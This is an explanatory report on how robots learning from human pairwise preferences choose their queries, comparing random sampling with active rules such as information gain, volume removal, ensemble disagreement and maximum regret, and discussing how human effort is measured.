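# Random and actively chosen queries in learning robot behaviour from human preferences

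## Learning robot behaviour by comparing pairs of movements

In preference-based reward learning, a robot shows a person two of its own movements and the person picks the better one. After enough answers, the robot has an estimate of what the person values. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) applied the method to driving simulations, home robots and lower-body exoskeletons. Each answer takes some of the person's time, so it matters which pairs the robot shows. It can draw them at random or compute which pair should teach it the most. Researchers have compared these two approaches since at least 2012.

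*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Four things matter in this task: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the mug stays. Suppose the person has demonstrated the task a few times, taking care over the laptop but paying little attention to how near the mug came to their own body. The robot then has good evidence about how to treat the laptop, but poor evidence about how far to stay from the person. To learn this, it can show the person two routes that differ mainly in how close they pass to them, and ask which is better.

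### Why people compare instead of programming or demonstrating

A robot that plans, or that learns by trial and error, needs a reward function, which is a rule that gives every behaviour a number, higher for better. An engineer could write one by hand, but for the mug this would mean deciding how many centimetres of clearance are worth how many degrees of tilt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward functions are hard to write. The engineer has to express the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The problem is worse in swarm robotics, where, according to *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the designer knows what the swarm as a whole should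 do but not what reward to give a single robot.

Robots can also learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from examples of a person doing the task and assumes that the examples are close to the best possible. Bıyık argued that they rarely are, because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints and people can only attend to so much at once. Some robots also have bodies so unlike a human one that nobody can show them what to do. Even a good demonstration may not show how people want the robot to behave. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, cited research on autonomous driving in which people wanted a car to drive more timidly than they did themselves.

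People could also score each movement. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons partly because it is difficult to put a number on a movement. To compare, a person only has to recognise the better movement. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some tasks and just as useful for learning. However, a comparison provides much less information than a demonstration, because it yields only a single choice between two complete movements, while a demonstration records what the person did at every time step.

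### The learning loop

Most systems of this kind run through the same five steps.

1. The robot produces trajectories, which are recorded or planned sequences of its states and actions. Merker and colleagues computed 50,000 of them in advance for each task, by taking direct motions between 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions and bending each in ten random ways. In the system of Christiano and colleagues the robot goes on generating new ones throughout training.
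2. The robot selects a pair from the candidate pool, the set of pairs available at that moment. This pair is the query. It may consist of two whole trajectories or of two segments, short pieces that Christiano and colleagues showed as clips of one to two seconds.
3. The person answers. Many systems allow only "this one" or "that one". Christiano and colleagues also let people say that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them.
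4. The robot refits its reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to the answers so far.
5. The robot plans a movement that scores well under the reward model, or trains its policy to do so. A policy is the rule by which the robot turns what it observes into what it does.

The steps can run in parallel. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy keeps training while the person answers, and each new reward model replaces the old one as soon as it is fitted.

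This report concerns the second step, where a researcher can change the selection rule without changing the rest of the program. In the algorithm from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), random and active querying differ only in the line that fetches the next pair from the pool.

### From answers to a reward model

To learn from an answer, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of segment $A$, the sum of the rewards at each of its time steps. The probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

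$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The probability that the person picks $A$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either movement. If $A$'s reward is higher by 2, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, which is odds of roughly 7.4 to 1. Each further unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a difference of 4 gives a probability of about 0.98. Many researchers also multiply the rewards by a constant for how consistent the person is. A large constant means the person almost always picks the movement with the higher reward, and a constant near zero means they guess.

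Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the answers that people actually gave. For each query, let $\mu(A)$ and $\mu(B)$ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose $A$, 0 and 1 if they chose $B$, and one half each if they called it a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that people could not compare. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

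$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \big[\mu(A) \log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log P(B \succ A)\big].$$

Suppose the current model gives $A$ an advantage of 2. The query adds about 0.13 to the loss if the person chooses $A$ and about 2.13 if they choose $B$, so a choice of $B$ tends to shift reward from $A$ towards $B$ when the model is fitted. A tie adds about 1.13, more than the 0.69 it would add if the two rewards were equal, so ties tend to bring the rewards of the two segments closer together.

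The model simplifies how people answer. Under its formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two movements grows, but a person can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and keeps every prediction below 0.95. The standard formula also includes everything that contributes to reward, as though the person had weighed all of it. Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own multiplier, which they set to zero for features that the person presumably ignored when answering.

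### Uniform sampling and the size of the choice

A set of $N$ segments contains $N(N-1)/2$ different pairs, so 1,000 segments make 499,500. Uniform sampling gives each candidate pair the same probability of being the next query, regardless of the person's earlier answers and the reward model's current predictions. If the robot excludes pairs it has already shown, the remaining pairs are equally likely, which makes a negligible difference in a pool this large. Active querying instead uses what the robot has learned so far to score candidate pairs, and asks about the pair with the best score. The formula for the score is called an acquisition function.

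Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 human answers per task. A bank of 1,000 trajectories makes 499,500 pairs, so 700 answers would cover about 0.14% of them. Merker and colleagues drew their queries from a training portion of 30,000 trajectories, which makes nearly 450 million pairs. A person will only ever see a tiny fraction of that many pairs, and the selection rule almost entirely determines which ones.

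Random queries are not always uniform over behaviours. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) compared active querying with a baseline that drew a starting state at random, drew two policies from the learner's initial beliefs and showed the person what each policy did from that state. The baseline did not use earlier answers. In some tasks, large regions of the space of policies lead to nearly identical movements, so the baseline kept producing pairs that were hard to tell apart. Random querying might have looked better with a large pool of varied trajectories.

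If a robot trains while it asks for preferences, its policy learns from earlier answers and also generates the movements in the pool. Those answers therefore influence which movements are available to compare, even when queries are drawn from the pool uniformly at random.

### Why an answer carries at most one bit

The information in an answer depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. If the robot gives probability $p$ to the answer "$A$ is better", the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

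$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p).$$

This value is largest, at exactly 1 bit, when $p$ is one half. It is about 0.53 when $p$ is 0.88, and zero when the answer is certain. An answer with two options cannot remove more uncertainty than there was about the answer beforehand, so each query yields at most one bit. Bıyık and colleagues noted this limit when they explained why the method needs so many queries, as did Zhou and Biyik.

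The robot usually learns less than this about the person's reward function, because some of the uncertainty in an answer is noise. The information gain of a query is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model. It equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the robot knew the true reward function. If the two movements are identical, the answer is a coin toss with an entropy of one bit, but it would still be a coin toss if the robot knew the true reward function, so the gain is zero. To gain close to a full bit, the robot has to find a pair on which its candidate reward functions split evenly while each makes a confident prediction.

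Each two-way answer gives at most one bit of information, which sets a minimum on the number of queries. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions with certainty takes about ten bits, and so at least ten two-way answers, however the queries are chosen. Allowing "equal" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1.58 bits per query. An active rule can only try to bring each query closer to the maximum, so the possible gain over random selection depends on how far below the maximum a random pair falls, which varies from one pool to another.

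### The two settings in use

Most of the research falls into one of two settings, and the selection step looks quite different in each.

In many robotics experiments the reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. For the mug, these include the four quantities above and irrelevant ones about an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The robot then has so few weights to learn that it can maintain a posterior, the probability distribution over possible reward functions given the answers so far. It computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each reward function's initial probability by the Bradley-Terry probability of each answer. In practice the robot represents the posterior by a set of samples, each a candidate reward function, and can check which answer each sample predicts for any query it is considering. The trajectories in these queries often come from a bank prepared in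 advance.

The drawback of linear rewards is their rigidity, which Bıyık and colleagues illustrated with a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. To express every possible ranking of the targets, a linear reward needs several features, such as the distance to each target, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot. As a middle way between linear rewards and neural networks, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit nonlinear rewards to the answers and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions.

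The other setting uses a neural network as the reward model and trains it alongside the robot's policy, with no hand-chosen features. The posterior is then hard to approximate, because even a simple Gaussian needs a table whose size grows with the square of the number of network weights. A network of 10,000 weights would need 100 million entries. The common substitute is an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamplings of the same answers and looked for pairs on which the models disagreed. Neural networks also tend to need more answers. Bıyık and colleagues put the typical requirement at tens of thousands of queries, which seems high as a general rule, since the human contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments answered between several hundred and several thousand per task.

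The settings can overlap. Zhou and Biyik paired a neural reward model with a fixed pool of trajectories and made the model's posterior manageable by letting the weights vary in only a few directions.

### Origins

Several of these ideas were already in use in 2012. Wilson and colleagues had an expert compare short runs that began from the same state, and kept a posterior over policies instead of rewards. Their expert was a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries in place of a person. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen ones. Choosing queries helped only slightly in two of their four tasks, balancing a bicycle and swinging a two-link robot into a handstand. In the same year, Akrour and colleagues built a system that demonstrated one new behaviour at a time, which a simulated expert ranked against the best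 so far. They modelled the expert's preferences as a linear function, and about two dozen rankings were enough for two benchmark problems. Sadigh and colleagues applied active querying to simulated driving in 2017. Their system synthesised new pairs of trajectories instead of picking them from a list, and it used volume removal, which favours queries expected to rule out much of the remaining probability over reward models whichever answer the system receives. It learned faster than methods that did not choose their queries, and they followed the simulations with a study of real users. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks that same year, with non-expert contractors answering the queries. They chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, called this a crude approximation, and found that it made performance worse in some tasks.

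## How a robot can choose its next query

Suppose the robot with the coffee mug has narrowed the possibilities to four reward models, which it considers equally likely. Models 1 and 2 give more reward for keeping well away from the person. Models 3 and 4 give more for a short route that passes close by. The robot could show any of three pairs:

- Pair A is the same route twice. Every model gives the person a probability of 0.5 of choosing the first option.
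- Pair B is a wide route and a close one. Models 1 and 2 put the probability of choosing the wide route at 0.95, and models 3 and 4 put it at 0.05.
- Pair C is a route that keeps the mug upright and one that spills the coffee. Every model gives the upright route 0.95.

The robot can learn only from pair B. For each of pairs A and C, all four models make the same prediction, so no answer would make one model more likely than another. A good acquisition function should therefore give B the highest score. Four common ones score the pairs as follows.

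| Pair | Average prediction | Predictive entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Ensemble disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules need a set of $M$ reward models and, for each model $\omega$, the probability $P(q \mid Q, \omega)$ of each answer $q$ to a query $Q$. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability. Here $M$ is 4, while *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) used 1,000 samples from the posterior. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for these methods, explains that planning the best sequence of queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. The robot therefore picks the best single query,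 updates its posterior on the answer and starts again.

### Predictive entropy and volume removal

The simplest rule picks the pair whose answer the robot is least able to predict. The robot averages the models' predictions and takes the entropy of the average:

$$\text{predictive entropy}(Q) = h(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\omega} P(\text{first} \mid Q, \omega).$$

This takes little compute, since it needs one prediction per model. Its weakness is that the average doesn't distinguish undecided models from confident models that disagree. The predictions average to 0.5 both when all four models are undecided and when they are confident but split two against two, so pairs A and B both get the maximum of 1 bit.

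Volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used for simulated driving, looks different but has the same weakness. Think of the posterior as one unit of weight spread over the models. When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. Volume removal skips the rescaling and measures how much weight has gone. Averaged over the possible answers, the loss is

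$$\text{volume removed}(Q) = 1 - \sum_{q} \Big( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\omega} P(q \mid Q, \omega) \Big)^2.$$

Each of the four models starts with a weight of 0.25. If the robot shows pair B and the person picks the wide route, the weights of models 1 and 2 fall to 0.2375 each and those of models 3 and 4 fall to 0.0125 each. This removes half the total weight, nearly all of it from the two models that predicted wrongly. If the robot shows pair A, every weight falls to 0.125. This also removes half the total, and both pairs score 0.5, but rescaling after pair A returns every model to its starting weight of 0.25.

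With two possible answers, the formula simplifies to $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This expression increases with $h(\bar p)$, so volume removal and predictive entropy rank every set of pairs in the same order.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query made of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. With $K$ options the score cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$. It reaches that limit when all answers are equally likely, and identical options guarantee that they are. (The printed proof squares each model's probability before averaging, which would give pair B only 0.095. The formula that the robot optimises averages first, as above. Identical options reach the limit either way.)

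Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. *Asking Easy Questions* explains that the optimisation problem has many local optima, and a numerical search usually stops at one of them before it finds the global optimum, which is useless. If that is right, a better optimiser could make the robot's questions worse.

Pairs that are nearly identical also make poor queries. The same paper gives the example of a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 splits this range in half, but nobody could see the difference. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) describes the same failure when people rank several trajectories. Ranking a set of similar trajectories removes a lot of volume but reveals little about the reward.

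An "about equal" button helps somewhat. In the answer model of *Asking Easy Questions*, a person who sees two identical trajectories presses it with probability 0.46 and picks each trajectory with probability 0.27. Because the three answers are not equally likely, the identical pair scores 0.64, slightly below the new maximum of 0.67. The pair is no longer the best query by this score, but the robot still learns nothing from it.

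### Information gain

The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* was to choose queries by their information gain, which the robot can estimate from the same set of models:

$$\text{information gain}(Q) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\omega} h\big(P(\text{first} \mid Q, \omega)\big).$$

The information gain is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. It is zero on pair A, where both terms are 1 bit, and on pair C, where both are 0.29 bits. On pair B the robot can't predict the answer at all, but each model can predict it with some confidence, so the gain is 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits.

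Calculating the uncertainty about the models directly gives the same number. Four equally likely models carry 2 bits of uncertainty. After an answer to pair B, two models have a probability of 0.475 each and the other two 0.025 each, which leaves 1.29 bits. But the computer never has to calculate these updated probabilities. It needs the same table of predictions as for volume removal, and the computation grows in the same way.

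The subtracted term also explains why information gain tends to pick queries that a person can answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a prediction is confident only when the two movements differ clearly in total reward. People who want a wide berth and people who want a short route therefore both see a clear difference in a high-gain pair, though they choose opposite options. A hard question gets a noisy answer, which the robot learns little from, and the formula accounts for this without Bıyık and colleagues having to add a bonus for easy questions. Participants in their study rated the resulting queries as easier.

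This depends on a realistic model of how people answer, as the paper acknowledges. If the robot assumes that people never make mistakes, every model predicts with certainty the answer to any pair with unequal rewards, so the subtracted term is zero and information gain equals predictive entropy. The robot would again ask about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. People can also find it hard to see a large gap in reward. If one route is safer for the laptop and the other keeps the mug more upright, the model may calculate a much higher total reward for one route while the person hesitates.

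If the designer knows that certain questions are hard for other reasons, they can subtract a penalty from the gain for those questions. One penalty tested in the paper was smallest for pairs in which one feature differed much more than any other, on the assumption that people find these pairs easier to interpret.

The 2019 paper also claimed a mathematical guarantee for choosing queries greedily by information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which develops the same method further, contradicts this claim, stating that the property the guarantee requires holds for a set of queries fixed in advance but not when each query depends on earlier answers.

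### Ensemble disagreement

With a neural reward model, the robot usually has an ensemble in place of samples from a posterior. Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the networks' predictions:

$$\text{disagreement}(Q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \big( P_m(\text{first} \mid Q) - \bar p \big)^2.$$

If the four models in the example are four networks, their predictions on pair B each differ from the average by 0.45, so the variance is 0.45², or about 0.20. The networks all agree on pairs A and C, so the variance there is zero. Choosing by disagreement therefore gives pair B, as choosing by information gain does.

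*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) measures disagreement by counting votes. If a fraction $p$ of the networks prefer the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. Pair B gets 0.25, the maximum. If four networks give another pair probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, it also gets 0.25 because the votes split evenly, although its information gain is only about 0.0003 bits. The variance of the probabilities is 0.0001, which reflects much better how little the robot would learn from the answer. Vote counts are also coarse, since three networks can only produce a score of zero or 2/9, so the robot cannot rank the pairs on which they split.

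Designers who use neural networks can choose queries by measures other than disagreement. Shin and colleagues also estimated information gain, treating the networks in their ensemble as samples from a posterior. They found that starting each network from different random weights made the ensemble varied enough. As an alternative to the ensemble, they tried dropout, in which the program switches off random units in a single network's last layer and repeats the prediction many times. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information each would provide, but left that to future work.

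Even the variance of predicted probabilities can steer the robot towards hard questions. *S-EPOA* (2024), a study of segments that people cannot tell apart, shows that the networks disagree more as two segments get closer in true reward, provided that every network's errors have the same spread. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the rewards are equal, so the same error in the estimated reward difference changes the prediction most there. An error of 0.1 moves the predicted probability by about 0.025 when the true difference is zero, by 0.011 when it is 2, and by 0.002 when it is 4.

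The proof also assumes that a network's error on one segment is independent of its error on the other. This cannot hold for identical segments, because any network gives both the same score and so predicts a preference probability of 0.5. The risk comes from pairs that the networks can distinguish but the person finds about equally good.

*APReL* uses "disagreement" in another sense, for a method that looks for two reward functions that are both likely and far apart, plans the best trajectory for each and shows the person both trajectories. This method is closer to maximum regret than to the variance of an ensemble.

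### Maximum regret

Choosing queries by information gain treats all information about the reward model as equally valuable, even though some of it never affects what the robot does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated driving task and compared each with the user's. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered at a few values because many different weights led to the same path. A robot using information gain can therefore ask questions to distinguish between weights that produce the same path.

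Their rule compares the consequences of getting the weights wrong. They describe tasks by cost, where lower is better. Let $P$ be the best path under weights $w_P$, and $Q$ the best path under weights $w_Q$. If the robot settles on $P$ but the person's true weights are $w_Q$, the regret is

$$r(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{\text{cost of } P \text{ under } w_Q}{\text{cost of } Q \text{ under } w_Q}.$$

If the person would put the cost of the robot's path at 30 and that of the best path at 20, the regret is 1.5. The robot adds the regret in both directions, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights, and looks for the pair with the highest result:

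$$\max_{w_P,\, w_Q} \; P(w_P \mid \text{answers})\, P(w_Q \mid \text{answers})\, \big[ r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P) \big].$$

The robot then shows the person $P$ and $Q$, two plausible paths, each of which would be a serious mistake if the other were right. Whichever path the person prefers, the answer is evidence against the other.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) gives a version based on differences in reward, which is easier to apply to the four models. Suppose the wide route is best under models 1 and 2, and the close route is best under models 3 and 4. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94, so acting on model 1 when model 3 is correct, or the reverse, would lose 2.94 in reward. Each model has a probability of 0.25, so pair B scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 5.89, or about 0.37. Pair A would score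 zero. Pair C would never come up, because no model's best route spills the coffee.

These queries are useful, and tend to be easy to answer, because the two paths differ a lot in cost under at least one plausible set of weights. Wilde and colleagues did not include the person's uncertainty in the score.

Choosing queries this way takes a lot of planning, because the robot needs the best path for every set of weights it considers. Searching over all weights at once is also a difficult optimisation problem. In the driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 sets of weights, computed a best path for each beforehand and searched the 40,000 combinations. Their planner sometimes returned a poor path, so they also checked a library of sampled paths for a better one. If finding the best behaviour means training a policy for hours, doing this for 200 reward functions is infeasible for most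 projects.

Maximum regret also suits only a designer who wants one good trajectory, because it ignores differences between reward functions that only affect how mediocre trajectories rank against each other. *APReL* therefore includes it as a method for finding the best trajectory, not for learning the whole reward function.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Ellis and colleagues kept the idea that only some differences between reward functions matter, but let the designer decide which ones. For example, a fourth pair, D, might be recorded on a table with an apple on it. One route passes near the apple and the other avoids it. Models 1 and 3 give a probability of 0.95 to the route that avoids it, and models 2 and 4 give 0.05. Information gain is 0.71 bits for pair D, the same as for pair B. But if the robot will only work on tables without apples, the answer to D has no effect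 on its behaviour, because models 1 and 2 will produce the same wide route and models 3 and 4 the same close one.

The designer expresses this with a function $f(\omega, \omega')$ that measures how well two reward models agree in the respects that matter. The robot then picks the query with the highest

$$G(Q) = \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\omega, \omega'} \big[ P(q \mid Q, \omega)\, P(q \mid Q, \omega')\, f(\omega, \omega') \big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\omega} \big[ P(q \mid Q, \omega) \big]}.$$

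This is the expected agreement between two models drawn at random from the posterior after the person has answered. Bayes' rule lets the robot calculate it by reweighting samples from the current posterior, so it doesn't have to draw a new set of samples for every possible answer to every candidate pair.

For the mug, let $f$ be 1 if two models lead to the same route and 0 if they don't. Before any question, two models drawn at random agree with a probability of 0.5. After an answer to pair B, one route has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, so the probability of agreement, $G$, rises to 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. For pairs A, C and D, $G$ stays at 0.5, so the rule picks B rather than the apple.

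Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of $f$. The first checks, on a chosen set of test pairs, whether the answers one model predicts are likely under the other. The second uses EPIC, a published distance between reward functions that ignores certain differences that cannot affect which policy is best. The third compares how two models distribute preference over a chosen set of trajectories. The test pairs or trajectories can come from the place where the robot will work, even if people answer the questions somewhere else. In one simulation, the robot asked about the movements of one make of arm to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient with another make.

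Information gain is a special case of this rule, with the logarithm of a model's posterior probability in place of $f$. Unlike information gain, the generalised version requires the designer to know in advance which differences matter. If somebody later puts an apple on the table, the robot will have skipped the question it needed. The generalised version also takes more computation, because it compares models in pairs, and 1,000 samples make nearly half a million pairs. A program can reduce this work by averaging over a random selection of pairs. Like the other Bayesian rules, it needs samples from a posterior, and Ellis and colleagues left large neural networks to future work.

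Choosing $f$ isn't always straightforward either. In a task about the quality of written comments, the version based on predicted answers did better than the version based on trajectory preferences, even on the latter's own measure. Ellis and colleagues suspected that the cause was looking only one query ahead.

### Spreading queries out

Coverage-based selection is an alternative that ignores the reward model. The robot measures how much candidate pairs differ and picks a set that represents the whole pool. A common procedure starts with any pair and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already in the set. This avoids repetition and gives rare movements a better chance of being chosen than uniform sampling does. But the robot may ask about a pair simply because nothing like it has come up yet. Strictly speaking, coverage based only on fixed features isn't active querying, since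 the person's answers never affect the choice.

Hybrid selection combines both ideas by using a score such as information gain to make a shortlist, then choosing queries from it that differ from one another. This is most useful when the robot selects several queries at once. Sampling a posterior and searching for the best query takes time, so the person has to wait if the robot does this after every answer. With a batch of ten queries, the robot does it only once, and several people can answer in parallel.

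Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs works badly, however, because they may all pose nearly the same question. Under a linear reward, the information gain of a pair depends on the difference between the features of its two trajectories, and a small change in that difference changes the gain only slightly. Pairs with a similar difference to the highest-scoring pair therefore score nearly as high.

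In the four-model example, a first answer to pair B is worth 0.71 bits, but a second question on which the models make the same predictions adds only 0.17, because the robot can already largely predict the answer. Even 0.17 is optimistic, since the calculation assumes that the person's mistakes on the two questions are independent. If the robot asks about B and D instead, each answer contributes 0.71 bits, for a total of 1.43 instead of 0.88. Scoring the questions individually would not reveal this advantage, because D and a copy of B have the same score.

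The robot can't feasibly try every combination to find the best batch. Biyik and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring candidates and noted that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of them. They proposed several shortcuts. The robot can sort the shortlist into ten clusters and take the most central query, or medoid, from each. It can also do this with only the queries on the shortlist's outer boundary, which usually lie farther apart. Or it can find the two most similar queries, discard the one with the lower score and repeat until ten remain.

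Their preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. For each query $i$, let $s_i$ be its information gain, raised to a power that sets how much the score should count against variety. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of queries $i$ and $j$, which is 1 if their feature differences are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The program fills a table with the values $L_{ij} = s_i S_{ij} s_j$, and the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to it. For two queries this is

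$$P(\{i, j\}) \propto s_i^2\, s_j^2\, (1 - S_{ij}^2).$$

Two identical queries have zero probability of being chosen together, however high their scores. Suppose a candidate has a near-copy, with a similarity of 0.99, and a more distant neighbour, with a similarity of 0.1. If all three have the same score, the candidate is about 50 times as likely to be paired with the distant neighbour as with the near-copy. If the distant neighbour's $s$ is half the candidate's, that pairing is still about 12 times as likely.

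We can picture each query as an arrow whose length reflects its score, with similar queries pointing in similar directions. The determinant grows with the volume that the arrows span, so it is large when they are long and point in different directions. Biyik and colleagues looked for the most probable batch instead of drawing one at random. Finding that batch exactly is also NP-hard, so their program repeatedly adds the query that increases the volume most.

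A robot picks the tenth query in a batch before it has the answers to the first nine. No method of spreading out the queries can make up for those missing answers, so larger batches reduce waiting but require more questions.

### Making a new pair or searching a pool

Besides a formula for scoring pairs of movements, the robot needs a way to find pairs to score. It can synthesise a query by searching over all the movements it could make, as in the driving system of Sadigh and colleagues. The search adjusts the starting state and every action in both movements until the score stops improving. For an arm with seven joints and two movements of 20 steps each, the actions alone amount to 280 numbers. In principle, this search can produce exactly the comparison the robot needs, even if the robot has never made either movement.

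In practice the search is slow and can stop at a mediocre local optimum. Biyik and colleagues shortened their experimental tasks to keep synthesis manageable, and reported that participants in an earlier study had complained about such a system's speed.

Most later systems score a finite pool instead. They usually fill the pool, or choose which part of it to score, at random, so the acquisition function only ranks candidates from a random draw. The program for *Asking Easy Questions* generated 500,000 pairs from uniformly random actions and chose the best. Shin and colleagues searched randomly chosen pairs of recorded snippets. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) drew segments uniformly from the replay buffer, the robot's store of past experience, and kept the pairs on which an ensemble of networks disagreed most.

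The number of candidates drawn limits how well any selection rule can do. With only one candidate, active querying is the same as uniform sampling. Suppose one pair in 100 is highly informative. A random draw of 10 candidates contains none of these pairs about 90% of the time, a draw of 100 contains none 37% of the time, and a draw of 1,000 almost always contains at least one. If only one pair in 1,000 is that informative, even a draw of 1,000 contains none 37% of the time.

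The source of the candidates can matter as much as their number. In a navigation task, Wilde and colleagues found that an information-based rule did very poorly when it chose from random paths, so they gave it the same planned paths as their own method. For a simulated lunar lander, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* trained ten policies on ten random reward functions and recorded 100 trajectories from each policy. This produced a pool of varied, purposeful flights rather than random actions. A random query from such a pool may be more useful than the best query from a pool of aimless movements.

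## How human effort and learning are measured

Researchers compare random and active querying by measuring how much the person had to do and how much the robot learned from it. Both can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine which strategy performs better.

### Counting and timing questions

The most common measure of effort is the number of queries. It is easy to record and works in both simulations and studies with people, but it doesn't reflect how long each question takes to answer.

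Christiano and colleagues also reported that their contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query, with clips of one to two seconds, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories but used less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than about a tenth as long. Counting only queries would therefore overstate how much more human effort their system needed.

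Clip length also affects how much the robot learns from an answer. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

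Human effort can also be measured by the amount of video, but this leaves out the time people spend deciding. For example, 700 queries with two 1.5-second clips each contain 35 minutes of footage, which a person can watch in 17.5 minutes if the clips play side by side. At four seconds per answer, the job takes about 47 minutes.

Total session time includes all of this, plus any waiting. Suppose a person takes 4 seconds per answer and the robot needs 10 seconds to update its reward model and choose its next question.

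| Strategy | Answering | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random queries | 400 s | 0 s | 400 s |
| 40 queries chosen one at a time | 160 s | 400 s | 560 s |
| 40 queries chosen in batches of ten | 160 s | 40 s | 200 s |

Compared with random querying, choosing queries one at a time cuts their number by 60% but makes the session 40% longer. With random querying, the person doesn't wait between queries, because the robot can draw the next pair without learning from the last answer. To match the 400 seconds of the random session, a robot that chooses one query at a time could ask only 28 queries, or would have to choose each of the 40 within 6 seconds. With batches of ten, it could ask 80 queries in 400 seconds, which allows for the extra queries that batches require. But if the chosen queries are harder and take 9 seconds each to answer, even a batched session of 40 queries takes 400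 seconds.

Computing times vary widely between methods. In the simulations of Zhou and Biyik, active learning with a budget of 60 queries took about 12 minutes (about 12 seconds per query) with their own method and 780 minutes (about 13 minutes per query) with the slowest alternative. With random queries, the same two methods took 10 and 572 minutes, so most of the time went into fitting the models, which a robot that asks random questions can do after the person has left.

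Time can also be converted into money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run on an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of queries further would bring diminishing returns. This is reasonable when anyone can be paid to answer, but less convincing for a home robot that has to learn its owner's preferences, because only the owner can answer.

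### Skips, ties and wrong answers

A person who skips a query has still spent time on it. If they skip 30 out of 100 queries, the robot has only 70 answers to learn from, so a study should report both the number of queries asked and the number answered.

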